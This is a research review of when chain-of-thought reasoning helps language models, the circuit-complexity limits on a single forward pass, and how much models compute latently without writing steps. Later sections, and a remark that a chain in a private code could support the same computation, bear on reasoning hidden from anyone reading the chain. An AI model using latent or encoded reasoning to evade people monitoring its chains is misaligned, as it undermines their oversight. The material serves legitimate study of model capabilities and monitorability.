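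Kurtulush acknowledges that putting short caps on direct answers only approximates a single pass, and that the design can't separate the benefit of writing down intermediate results from that of the extra computation. The study is recent but uses older models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which was one of the 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested in 2024. For newer models, we need comparisons of reasoning models with thinking switched on and off.

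### Why "think step by step" adds little now

When Kojima and colleagues added this phrase in 2022, their model wrote out its steps instead of just giving an answer, so they were measuring the effect of a chain of thought. Reasoning models write out their steps without the phrase, and *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 does too, although it isn't a reasoning model.

Suppose a model scores 30% when it answers directly, 85% by default because it writes a chain, and 86% when the prompt asks for one. In this invented example, the request adds only 1 point because the model already writes a chain, which raises its score by 55 points over direct answers. So when a prompt stops helping, you can infer almost nothing about whether the model still needs to reason in writing. Testing that requires measuring its score without the chain.

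### Switching the thinking off

Hybrid models have a setting that turns their reasoning on or off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 63% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, with thinking on and 24% with it off. But the answers with thinking off still averaged 4,062 tokens, against 11,394 with it on, and they contained the word "wait" 646 times. The 39-point gap is therefore between a long chain and a shorter one. Answering without a chain would presumably have scored below 24%.

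The same problem affects *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, which used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When the researchers filled in the thinking block, the model went straight to writing a solution. It did as well as with full thinking on two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, using less than a third of the tokens. It did worse on competition maths and coding when given a single attempt.

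The result changed when both modes used the same number of tokens. With about 700 tokens on problems from AMC 2023, another maths competition, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking block and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking was ahead again on a single attempt. The researchers enforced each budget by interrupting the model and demanding a final answer, so at 700 tokens many of the thinking runs were probably cut off early, while the shorter chains written without the thinking block could finish.

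Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, controlled for differences in training. They had one large teacher model answer the same prompts with reasoning on and off, then trained small models on one set of outputs or the other. At 14 billion parameters, the models trained on reasoning scored 21.1 points higher on open-ended maths questions, 14.7 higher on multiple-choice maths, and 8.1 higher on both kinds of general question. At half a billion parameters, the models trained on reasoning scored 6.1 points lower on general multiple-choice questions.

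These comparisons favour reasoning, because its training examples were 5 to 20 times longer. When Boizard and colleagues matched computation instead of size, training a larger model on ordinary answers usually worked better. Reasoning did as well only on open-ended tasks, and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. They conclude that the answer format matters more than the subject. This is true when deciding whether reasoning is worth the extra computation, since a multiple-choice answer takes very little computation without it. But subject still matters for accuracy at a given size. With reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 21.8 points on multiple-choice maths and 5.2 on general multiple-choice questions.

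### Simple facts

A chain of thought can help a model recall a single fact, even though such recall involves no steps to write down. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions from each of two sets of mostly one-step factual questions. All three models did better on both sets with reasoning on. Reasoning helped no more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

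To see why, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so some of the benefit came from the extra passes alone. Real reasoning raised accuracy further, apparently because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer. The researchers recovered most of the improvement with reasoning off by giving the model a short list of those facts, excluding any that gave away the answer.

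*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports similar gains for later models on facts they had already stored. Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reversed ones, which give the direct question's answer and ask for its subject.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the small gains on knowledge questions reported in 2024. Those came from MMLU and ARC, which are multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer. The newer tests require the model to produce the answer itself, so the difference in results could come from the task as much as from the models.

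### Puzzles of increasing difficulty

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles that can be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

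The models without thinking did as well or better on the easiest puzzles. Thinking helped on medium-difficulty ones, and both versions scored close to zero on the hardest. *AdaptThink* similarly found a clear benefit from thinking only on hard problems. However, the models without thinking still used more than a single pass, because their answer was a list of moves, and each move they wrote could help them find the next, much as in a chain of thought.

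The collapse on hard puzzles attracted the most criticism. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river by boat, with limits on who can be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so the scores on those puzzles are meaningless. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

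Lawsen also argued that long solutions run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, but Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their lists of moves short on purpose, and cites outputs in which they wrote that they were doing so. Several models wrote a correct program to print the moves for 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

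A model can know the method and still fail to carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake, because small errors add up, as in long calculations. Shojaee and colleagues found that putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help either, which suggests that the difficulty is in executing the steps, as in Sprague and colleagues' experiment with maths programs. The models tested date from early 2025, so the exact breaking points don't apply to current ones.

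### Tasks where a chain lowers accuracy

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chain of thought also hurts models on six of these tasks, and found large drops in performance on three.

In the first, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules about which letter can come next, then decides whether a new string follows the same rules. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o scored 87.5% directly and 64.4% with a chain. Claude 3 Opus lost 8.0 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 8.8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no loss. The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, is between two different models, because o1-preview's reasoning couldn't be turned off. On a smaller set of questions, o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o answering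 directly scored 94.0%.

The second task was to pick out a face seen earlier from five candidates. All six models did worse with a chain, by 2.0 to 14.4 points, although one of the drops could be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. The researchers had generated the faces in each set to match the same description of hair, eyes, age and other features, so a model that relied on a description in words would lose the visual detail it needed to tell them apart.

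In people, this effect depends on the timing of the experiment. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a replication across 31 laboratories found that describing a face straight after seeing it reduced correct identifications by only 4 points, compared with 22 to 25 in the original experiments. With the original timing, the effect was close to its original size. Liu and colleagues left out the task that often separates the two stages in human studies, so the comparison with people is loose, but the models' losses don't depend on that comparison.

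In the third task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature gave the right group for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique number plate. GPT-4o learned the whole list in an average of 2.9 rounds when answering directly and 12.5 with a chain. With the chain, it got stuck at eight out of ten, as it would if it kept applying the simple rule and ignoring the exceptions. When the prompt included an instruction to match number plates, the chain no longer put it at a disadvantage, so the problem was the strategy the model had followed in its chain.

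The other three tasks gave mixed results. On a task about spotting contradictions, GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% with a chain, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Human difficulties are therefore useful only as a hint about where chains might hurt. Liu and colleagues calculate that their six tasks produced far larger losses than random draws from Sprague and colleagues' results would, but they treat 50 comparisons from only six tasks as independent, which overstates the certainty.

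Later work has extended these results more than it has repeated them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the letter-string finding and examines whether reasoning also changes models' performance on tests of unconscious associations. That is a different task, so the evidence for large losses on letter strings still comes from the 2024 models.

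### Losses from reasoning for too long

The chains that hurt in these experiments were mostly ordinary prompted ones, so excessive length is an unlikely cause. On other tasks, a chain helps at first but lowers accuracy as it gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews several studies of this, including one that attributes the drop to the same build-up of errors. Shojaee and colleagues saw something similar in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on easy puzzles, where it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones.

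Long chains also go with wrong answers because models write more when a question is hard for them. Boizard and colleagues found that chains leading to wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those leading to right ones. But stopping the models at a length threshold lost as much in accuracy as it saved in computation, which suggests that length wasn't causing most of the errors.

The clearest evidence that length itself can do harm comes from dummy text that repeats "Let me think." On one of the two sets of factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved as this text grew to about 2,000 tokens, then got steadily worse up to 16,000. The text contained no reasoning, so reasoning errors couldn't have caused the decline. But 16,000 tokens of one repeated sentence is an unusual input, and real chains may behave differently.

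Some apparent losses from chain-of-thought come from training. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that training models to reason about maths made them slightly worse at following instructions. *Medmarks* (2026) found that reasoning versions of models usually beat ordinary ones on medical questions, but the Ministral family's reasoning versions did worse on almost every dataset. The two versions in such comparisons have different parameters, so the reasoning model could still do worse even if it answered without a chain.

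### What has changed since 2024

Adding "think step by step" to a prompt now gives little of the benefit it once did, while a chain of thought now also helps with factual recall. The largest gains are still in maths, but some now appear on much harder problems. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scores 13.4% on the 2024 AIME and o1 scores 83.3%, although the gap could come from better training as well as longer reasoning.

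The same paper compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini on a range of other tasks. The smallest gains from o3-mini, and some losses, were mostly on tasks involving common sense, humour, sarcasm and causation. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) reports a similar split in models that work with images, where thinking helped smaller models most in subjects that involve a lot of numbers.

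Results on social reasoning are mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people believe or want. Reasoning models did better than ordinary models from the same series on the ToMBench benchmark, but worse in every pairing on the ToMATO benchmark. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, extended thinking helped models see past the literal meaning of a request, but on some questions about everyday physics it led them to abandon a correct first answer.

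## What can a single forward pass not compute?

A single forward pass can't carry out a series of dependent steps whose length keeps growing with the input. A 32-layer model has more positions to process in parallel for a 20,000-token question than for a 20-token one, but it still has only 32 layers to apply in sequence. A chain of thought avoids this limit, which might be why chains help most with maths. The theory is well supported for problems that can get longer without limit, but it explains less of the pattern on real benchmarks than you might expect.

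### A parallel task and a serial task

Adding numbers modulo 60 works like adding minutes on a clock, where 0 follows 59. To add 25, 50, 25 and 40, you could keep a running total, which goes 25, 15, 40, 20. You could also count how often each number occurs and work out 2 × 25 + 50 + 40 = 140, which is 20 more than two full hours. Because the order doesn't matter, a thousand people could count different parts of a long list at the same time, without waiting for earlier results.

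Now take the 60 rotations that turn a regular dodecahedron (a solid with 12 five-sided faces) onto itself. Mathematicians call this group A5. Doing several of these rotations in a row always has the same effect as one of the 60, and the task is to say which one. The group has a second form that is easier to work through by hand: the 60 orderings of five objects that you can reach with an even number of swaps. Let move P shift the objects in the first three places one place to the right, with the third going back to the first place. Let move Q do the same in the last three places. Here are two lists that contain the same four moves:

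| Moves | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, P, Q | ABCDE | CABDE | CAEBD | ECABD | ECDAB |
| P, P, Q, Q | ABCDE | CABDE | BCADE | BCEAD | BCDEA |

Both lists use each move twice but end differently, so counting the moves isn't enough to find the final order. Q's effect depends on which letters are in the last three places when it is applied. The task is therefore serial, meaning that each step depends on the result of the one before.

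Some of this work can be done in parallel. You can work out what P followed by Q does before you know the order of the letters, so different people could combine different pairs of moves, then combine the results in pairs until one move is left. Eight moves would take three rounds instead of seven steps in a row, and a thousand moves would take ten. That is much quicker, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

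### Circuits with a fixed depth

Theorists compare tasks like these by the kind of circuit that could solve them. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which turns some 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. A majority gate gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes it possible to count. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence even if all others happen in parallel.

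The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow with the input, but only polynomially (like n² or n³ for an input of length n, rather than 2ⁿ). Without that limit, a circuit could simply store the answer to every possible input. Two related classes help to place TC0:

| Class | Gates | Depth as the input grows | Examples of what it contains |
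|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND and OR with any number of inputs, and NOT | Fixed | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Fixed | Counting, sorting, multiplying, adding a list modulo 60 |
| NC1 | AND and OR with two inputs, and NOT | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Combining a list of A5 rotations |

A forward pass resembles a TC0 circuit because its depth is fixed and each layer can add up values from every position at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on an earlier proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the model's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

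### What a growing chain adds

The effect of a chain of thought depends on how fast its length grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a chain whose length grows with the logarithm of n adds little, and they know of no concrete problem on which it would help. If the length grows in proportion to n, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Tracking A5 rotations takes a machine with 60 states, one for each orientation. With about n² steps, the model can determine whether a network of one-way links contains a route between two points. If the length can grow as any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

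In the proof, a slightly modified transformer uses each token to carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can reproduce any circuit of T logic gates by writing a chain of T tokens. Suppose a circuit computes "b AND NOT a" with inputs a = 0 and b = 1. In the first pass, the model looks up a, flips it and writes 1. In the next, it looks up b and the token it has just written, and writes 1 as the answer. Each pass computes only one gate, and writing the result back into the text, as they put it, resets its depth to zero, so the depth of the circuit doesn't matter.

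A short chain adds little because a circuit can check every possible version of it in parallel. If each token is either 0 or 1, a chain of 10 tokens has 1,024 versions. The circuit keeps the one in which every token is what the model would have written next. Checking them all takes many more gates but hardly any more depth. The number of versions doubles with each token, so the circuit stays within the size limit only if the chain grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

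When Li and colleagues trained small transformers, the results broadly followed the theory. Models that had to combine rearrangements of five objects without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing a number from one to five. Training on every intermediate result didn't help unless the model could write those results down. With a chain, even shallow models did well. Shallow models could add moderately long lists of numbers modulo 7 without a chain.

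### The ceiling of a task

These proofs show that a suitable transformer can solve a serial task with a chain. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask what any transformer can still do once its chain is gone. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it, where "shallow" means fixed depth and polynomial size. For a random question x with the right answer y(x),

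ceiling = the highest value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over all shallow circuits C.

These results assume fixed limits on a model's depth and size while the questions get longer. Running the model a constant number of times still counts as shallow, because the total depth stays fixed. Ten passes through 32 layers, for example, come to 320 layers however long the question is. The ceiling on what a single pass can compute therefore also applies to a direct answer of several tokens, as long as the answer's length doesn't grow with the question.

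Addition modulo 60 has an accuracy ceiling of 100%. For randomly chosen A5 rotations, the ceiling is 1/60, or about 1.7%, the same as guessing. Other tasks have ceilings between guessing and 100%. If the moves can be any of the 120 orderings of five objects, a circuit can count the moves that involve an odd number of swaps and so determine which half of the 120 contains the answer. The ceiling is then 1/60, twice the 1/120 from guessing.

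He and colleagues use this definition to prove three theorems, which they call necessity, depth and locality. Under the necessity theorem, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling when you replace a finished chain with something that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or a copy of the question. The passes that wrote the original chain no longer affect the answer. It now depends only on a shallow way of producing the replacement and one pass that reads it along with the question, which together make a shallow circuit.

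The depth theorem shows that no shallow circuit can closely imitate chains that lift a model's accuracy above the ceiling. If the model were given chains written by a shallow circuit in place of its own, its accuracy would be at most the ceiling, by the necessity theorem. But the swap can't lower accuracy by more than the difference between the two sets of chains, measured on a scale from 0 (the same chains with the same probabilities) to 1 (no chain in common). So if a model scores 80% on A5 with its own chains, any shallow imitation must differ from them by at least 0.78. The tokens in a successful chain therefore have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the length of the question.

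The locality theorem is about the last pass, which reads the question and the finished chain and gives the answer. One pass is a shallow circuit, so some shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does. Any work too serial for a shallow circuit must have happened while the model was writing the chain. For A5 rotations, the chain might end with the final orientation, and the last pass would only have to copy it.

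All three theorems hold regardless of the model's training. They don't require the chain of thought to describe the model's reasoning accurately, or even to be readable, so a chain written in a private code could support the same computations.

### Erasing the chain

To test the theorems, He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 elements. The models learned to write a running result after each element, and the last result was the answer. On A5, four-layer models scored 100% at every length. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, the level of guessing.

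This drop agrees with the predicted ceiling, but erasing the chain had the same effect on addition modulo 60, where the ceiling is 100%. The models had learned to read the answer from the chain, so they never needed to work it out in a single pass. The drop shows that these models relied on their chains, but not that the task requires one.

The models that never wrote a chain provide better evidence. He and colleagues trained them to predict the running result at every position in a single pass. On lists of 128 elements, models with four layers added modulo 60 perfectly but did no better than chance on A5. Models with two layers could track about the first 8 rotations in a list, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110.

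One layer can clearly handle more than one step, since two layers were enough for eight rotations, and doubling the layers nearly quadrupled the number of rotations. The lists in this comparison stopped at 128, so the figure for eight layers might be higher with longer lists.

Training often failed to find solutions that a single pass could carry out. Models trained only on the final answer learned nothing, even for eight numbers modulo 60. He and colleagues also tested a third group, A4 × Z5, which has 60 elements and a ceiling of 100% even though order matters. Without a chain, their models learned only the part of the answer that counting can settle, which left four candidates, and they were right a quarter of the time. On A5, models that wrote only every second running result also did no better than guessing. They had to combine only two new rotations in each pass, and other four-layer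 models could track 30, so the cause was probably training rather than depth.

The researchers then put the same tasks into words for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object with 60 named orientations, such as "Upright-North", listed the rotations to apply, and stated where each rotation led from every orientation. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens. Another task was to count marked items in a text. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, with its own chain and with filler of the same length in its place:

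| Task | Ceiling for long lists | 4 elements | 8 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 rotations | 1.7% | 62% → 1% | 29% → 1% |
| Addition modulo 60 | 100% | 60% → 1% | 14% → 1% |
| A4 × Z5 | 100% | 65% → 3% | 24% → 1% |
| Counting marked items | 100% | 99% → 97% | 97% → 38% |

On A5, no model scored above 3% at any length without its chain of thought. But the models did just as badly on the two groups with a ceiling of 100%. He and colleagues had expected almost no loss there and acknowledge that they were wrong. The models seem to have solved all three tasks by following the list one step at a time. This isn't too surprising, because the prompt used the same invented names for every group and didn't indicate that one of the tasks was just addition.

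Depth also doesn't explain the failure at four rotations. If a two-layer transformer can track eight, a large model with dozens of layers has enough layers to track four. The small models trained only on this task learned to do it in a single pass, but Qwen3-32B hasn't.

Erasing the chain of thought lowers scores as much on ordinary maths problems. He et al. let four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish thinking, then replaced the contents of the thinking block and made the models answer at once. Filler lowered their scores by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from the MATH benchmark. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME. Random tokens, a repeated question and an empty block had similar effects.

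When filler replaced the chain, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to between 13% and 33%, with the largest model scoring highest. Kurtulush's direct-answer score for the older Qwen-2.5-32B on MATH was close to 33%, which suggests that the low scores aren't just due to the filler confusing the models.

Shuffling the sentences in a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the models could still find the sentence with the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy about as much as erasing the chain. The researchers attribute this drop to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. But they also prove that two models with identical chains can react to shuffling in opposite ways, so the drop may only mean that these models can't read scrambled text.

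The paper concludes that all its results match the theorems exactly. But the necessity theorem only sets an upper limit on accuracy without chain-of-thought, so accuracy far below that limit is also consistent with the theorem.

### What the A5 ceiling assumes

The ceiling for A5 depends on the unproven assumption that NC1 contains problems that are not in TC0. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that combining A5 rotations is as hard as any problem in NC1, because a shallow circuit for it could be turned into a shallow circuit for any of the others. If TC0 turned out to contain all of NC1, the ceiling for A5 would be 100%. Li and colleagues rely on the same assumption for their result on rearrangements and describe it as a widely held conjecture.

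The assumption implies that a shallow circuit must fail on some long lists of rotations. It takes another argument to show that the circuit can't beat guessing on random lists. He and colleagues adapt one from Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, which works by disguising a list. Take a list g₁, …, gₙ with the answer y, pick random rotations h₀, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ with

hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ

where h⁻¹ is the rotation that undoes h. When you combine the new list, each h in the middle cancels with its inverse, which leaves h₀⁻¹ y hₙ. You know h₀ and hₙ, so you can recover y. The disguised list itself is completely random.

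Suppose a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists. You could give it many disguised copies of one difficult list in parallel and work out y from the pattern of its answers. This would solve every list at a fixed depth, which contradicts the assumption.

Li and colleagues also have a result that doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. If a model stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, a single pass lies in AC0, and AC0 circuits provably can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Yet small transformers that He and colleagues trained on strings of 8 to 256 digits learned to do this without a chain in 15 of 18 runs. Those transformers also used fixed precision, so the limit must apply only to longer strings.

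### How deep are real models?

Every bound in this section concerns inputs that grow without limit, so none of them rules out solving a short problem in a single pass. At any fixed length, a large enough shallow circuit can solve the task, even if it has to store the answer to every possible input.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how deep some real models are when you break them down into operations on at most two numbers. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models run from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, at the longest input each model accepts. For an input of T tokens, the bound for the largest model is

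11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

so doubling the input adds only 20. The logarithm comes from adding numbers in pairs, since a sum of 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds. Most of this depth goes into the multiplications and sums inside the layers, so it would be a mistake to read 11,662 as a number of reasoning steps. But it leaves plenty of room for problems with a handful of steps.

Depth has grown slowly in recent years. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, which counts depth slightly differently, finds that no open model with an ordinary chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

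Some newer designs would relax the limit. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. If that number is fixed, the model can handle longer problems but still has a limit. If it grows with the length of the problem, the model can do serial work without writing out intermediate steps.

### Do real benchmarks have a ceiling?

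Strictly speaking, neither MATH-500 nor AIME has a ceiling, because a ceiling is defined only for sets of questions that can get longer, and a shallow circuit could store the answers to 500 fixed questions. To calculate a ceiling, you would first have to decide which infinite family of problems the benchmark represents.

He and colleagues treat the accuracy that remains after the chain of thought is erased as the share of a benchmark that needs no serial work. This accuracy is better understood as a minimum for that share, because a model trained differently might answer more of the questions without a chain.

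Calling a benchmark "parallel" or "serial" is therefore a judgement, and it partly depends on which questions you include. He et al. show this with A5 itself. If at most three rotations in a list move the object, a shallow circuit can find and combine them, however long the list is. The judgement also depends on the method used to solve the problem. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 takes only a few operations.

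### How much of the pattern does depth explain?

Limited depth fits the pattern of chain-of-thought gains, since maths problems often involve several calculations that depend on earlier ones, while most commonsense questions don't need a long series of steps. It also fits the results of Sprague and colleagues' experiment on planning and execution.

However, current models probably fail to solve school maths problems directly because they haven't learned to do all the calculations in a single pass, not because they have too few layers. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, but it usually failed on GSM8K problems with four or more calculations when Kurtulush asked for a direct answer. This can't be compared directly with the 30 rotations that a four-layer model can track, because a calculation takes more depth than a rotation. Still, a few sums with small numbers should fit into 64 layers.

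Chain-of-thought also helps on tasks where depth shouldn't matter. A shallow circuit can count, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy at counting marked items in a 16-element list fell from 97% to 17% without chain-of-thought. Gekhman and colleagues found gains in factual recall, another such task.

Another reason the explanation is incomplete is that "symbolic" and "serial" are different properties. A symbolic task has an accepted formal system behind it, but its steps don't always have to wait for one another. All four combinations are possible:

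| | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Adding a list modulo 60, multiplying two long numbers | Combining A5 rotations |
| Not symbolic | Saying where on a river you could fill a cup | Predicting how a long negotiation will end, when each offer depends on the last reply |

Sprague and colleagues sorted their tasks by whether they were symbolic, while circuit theory is about whether a task is serial. The two properties often occur together because formal systems make it easy to build long problems out of small steps. To find out which one accounts for the gains, researchers would need tasks that have only one of them. The group problems come closest, since all of them are symbolic but only A5 is serial. On lists of four elements, chain-of-thought raised Qwen3-32B's score by 61 points on A5 and 59 on addition modulo 60, so whether the task was serial made almost no difference to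 the gain.

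## How much can current models work out in a single pass?

Some recent models can do several calculations that depend on one another before they write anything, and many do better when meaningless tokens are placed between the question and the answer. They are less reliable at combining facts from memory. The evidence comes mostly from artificial tasks, where researchers can control which steps a model needs.

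### Sums answered at once

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on two kinds of arithmetic and made them answer immediately. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The other was to evaluate an expression with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99. A shorter example is ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder after division. The addition and the remainder don't depend on each other, so a model can compute both in parallel, then subtract to get 3 and double it to get 6.

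Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.8% of the expressions and 71.8% of the products right. Qwen3-235B got 69.6% of the products right but only 11.0% of the expressions. The products usually take several tokens, so the model usually needs more than one pass to give them, but it has no room to write out the multiplication.

GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the expressions and 98.5% on the products, while GPT-5.2 scored 23.2% and 33.2%. This could be a real advance, but it's hard to be sure because Baherwani and colleagues turned off reasoning through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and couldn't control how each provider ran its model. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on the products through OpenRouter and 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves.

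*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used a more clearly serial task, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. A problem might state that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then ask for 3da − 79. The steps give 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Answering directly, DeepSeek V3 got 31% of these problems right and Kimi K2 got 18%.

The variable names are nonsense and the numbers are random, so the models can't have memorised the answers. They could take an algebraic shortcut, since the calculation simplifies to 6 × 51 − 142, but DeepSeek V3 seems to go through the steps in order at least some of the time. When the researchers read its activations just before it answered, the intermediate values appeared in earlier layers and the answer in later ones.

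### Questions that chain facts

A two-hop question joins two facts without naming the thing that connects them, which is called the bridge entity. Completing "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" requires both who sang the song and who that singer's mother was. The bridge entity is the singer, Stevie Wonder. A three-hop question adds another fact, such as the town where his mother was born.

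Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* For the first hop, they checked whether the model recalled Stevie Wonder internally more when the prompt mentioned his song than when it mentioned another singer's. For the second, they checked whether strengthening that recall made the model use its knowledge of his mother more. For some types of question, more than 80% of prompts showed signs of both hops. On average, though, the evidence was strong only for the first hop, and larger models were better at the first but not the second.

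A correct answer alone doesn't show that a model completed either hop. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year, but it could guess the United States just because she is American. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving out questions where the first entity (here, Johansson) and the answer probably appeared together in the training data.

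As a stricter control, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on fictional facts, then asked questions that combined them (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*). The models could answer these with a chain of thought. Without one, they could still answer if the two facts had appeared together in training or were both in the prompt, but they failed completely if they had learned the facts separately. Models see most real facts in many documents, so this failure doesn't mean they can't combine well-known facts without a chain of thought.

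Newer models can sometimes make three hops between real facts. According to Brauer and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found in 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro got 18% of three-hop questions right when answering directly, and 34% when the prompt included 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) as filler.

### Why a second fact is harder to reach

A model can start looking up Stevie Wonder's mother in its first layers if the question names him. If the question names only one of his songs, the model has to identify him first, and by then the layers that store who his mother is may already have run. To answer reliably without writing his name down, the model would need another copy of that fact in its later layers.

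A 2024 experiment by Eden Biran and others, which Brauer and colleagues describe, supports this explanation. Biran's team found that models identified the bridge entity in early layers and looked up the second fact in later ones. When the team copied activations from a late layer into an earlier one, giving the model another chance at the second lookup, they corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. But the two steps may not always follow this order across layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines that question.

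Combining facts can also be hard when neither depends on the other. Brauer and colleagues asked for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, which is 74 + 6 = 80. The question names both elements, so a model can look up the two numbers in parallel, but DeepSeek V3 got only 21% of these sums right. It got 61% on two-hop questions that ask for one letter of a name, such as the last letter of Haryana's capital city. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the letter questions have far fewer possible answers and some letters are much more common than others at the end of a name.

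### Two traced answers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They looked for patterns in its activations that stood for recognisable ideas, then worked out which patterns influenced which others. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Dallas" activated a pattern for Texas, while another part of the network activated one for naming a capital. Together these patterns led to "Austin", so the model had identified the state without writing it.

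A pattern can be present in the activations without affecting the answer, so the researchers also changed the activations to see whether the answer changed. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work, gives the example of the prompt "the opposite of small is". When the researchers replaced the activations for "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model answered "little" instead of "large".

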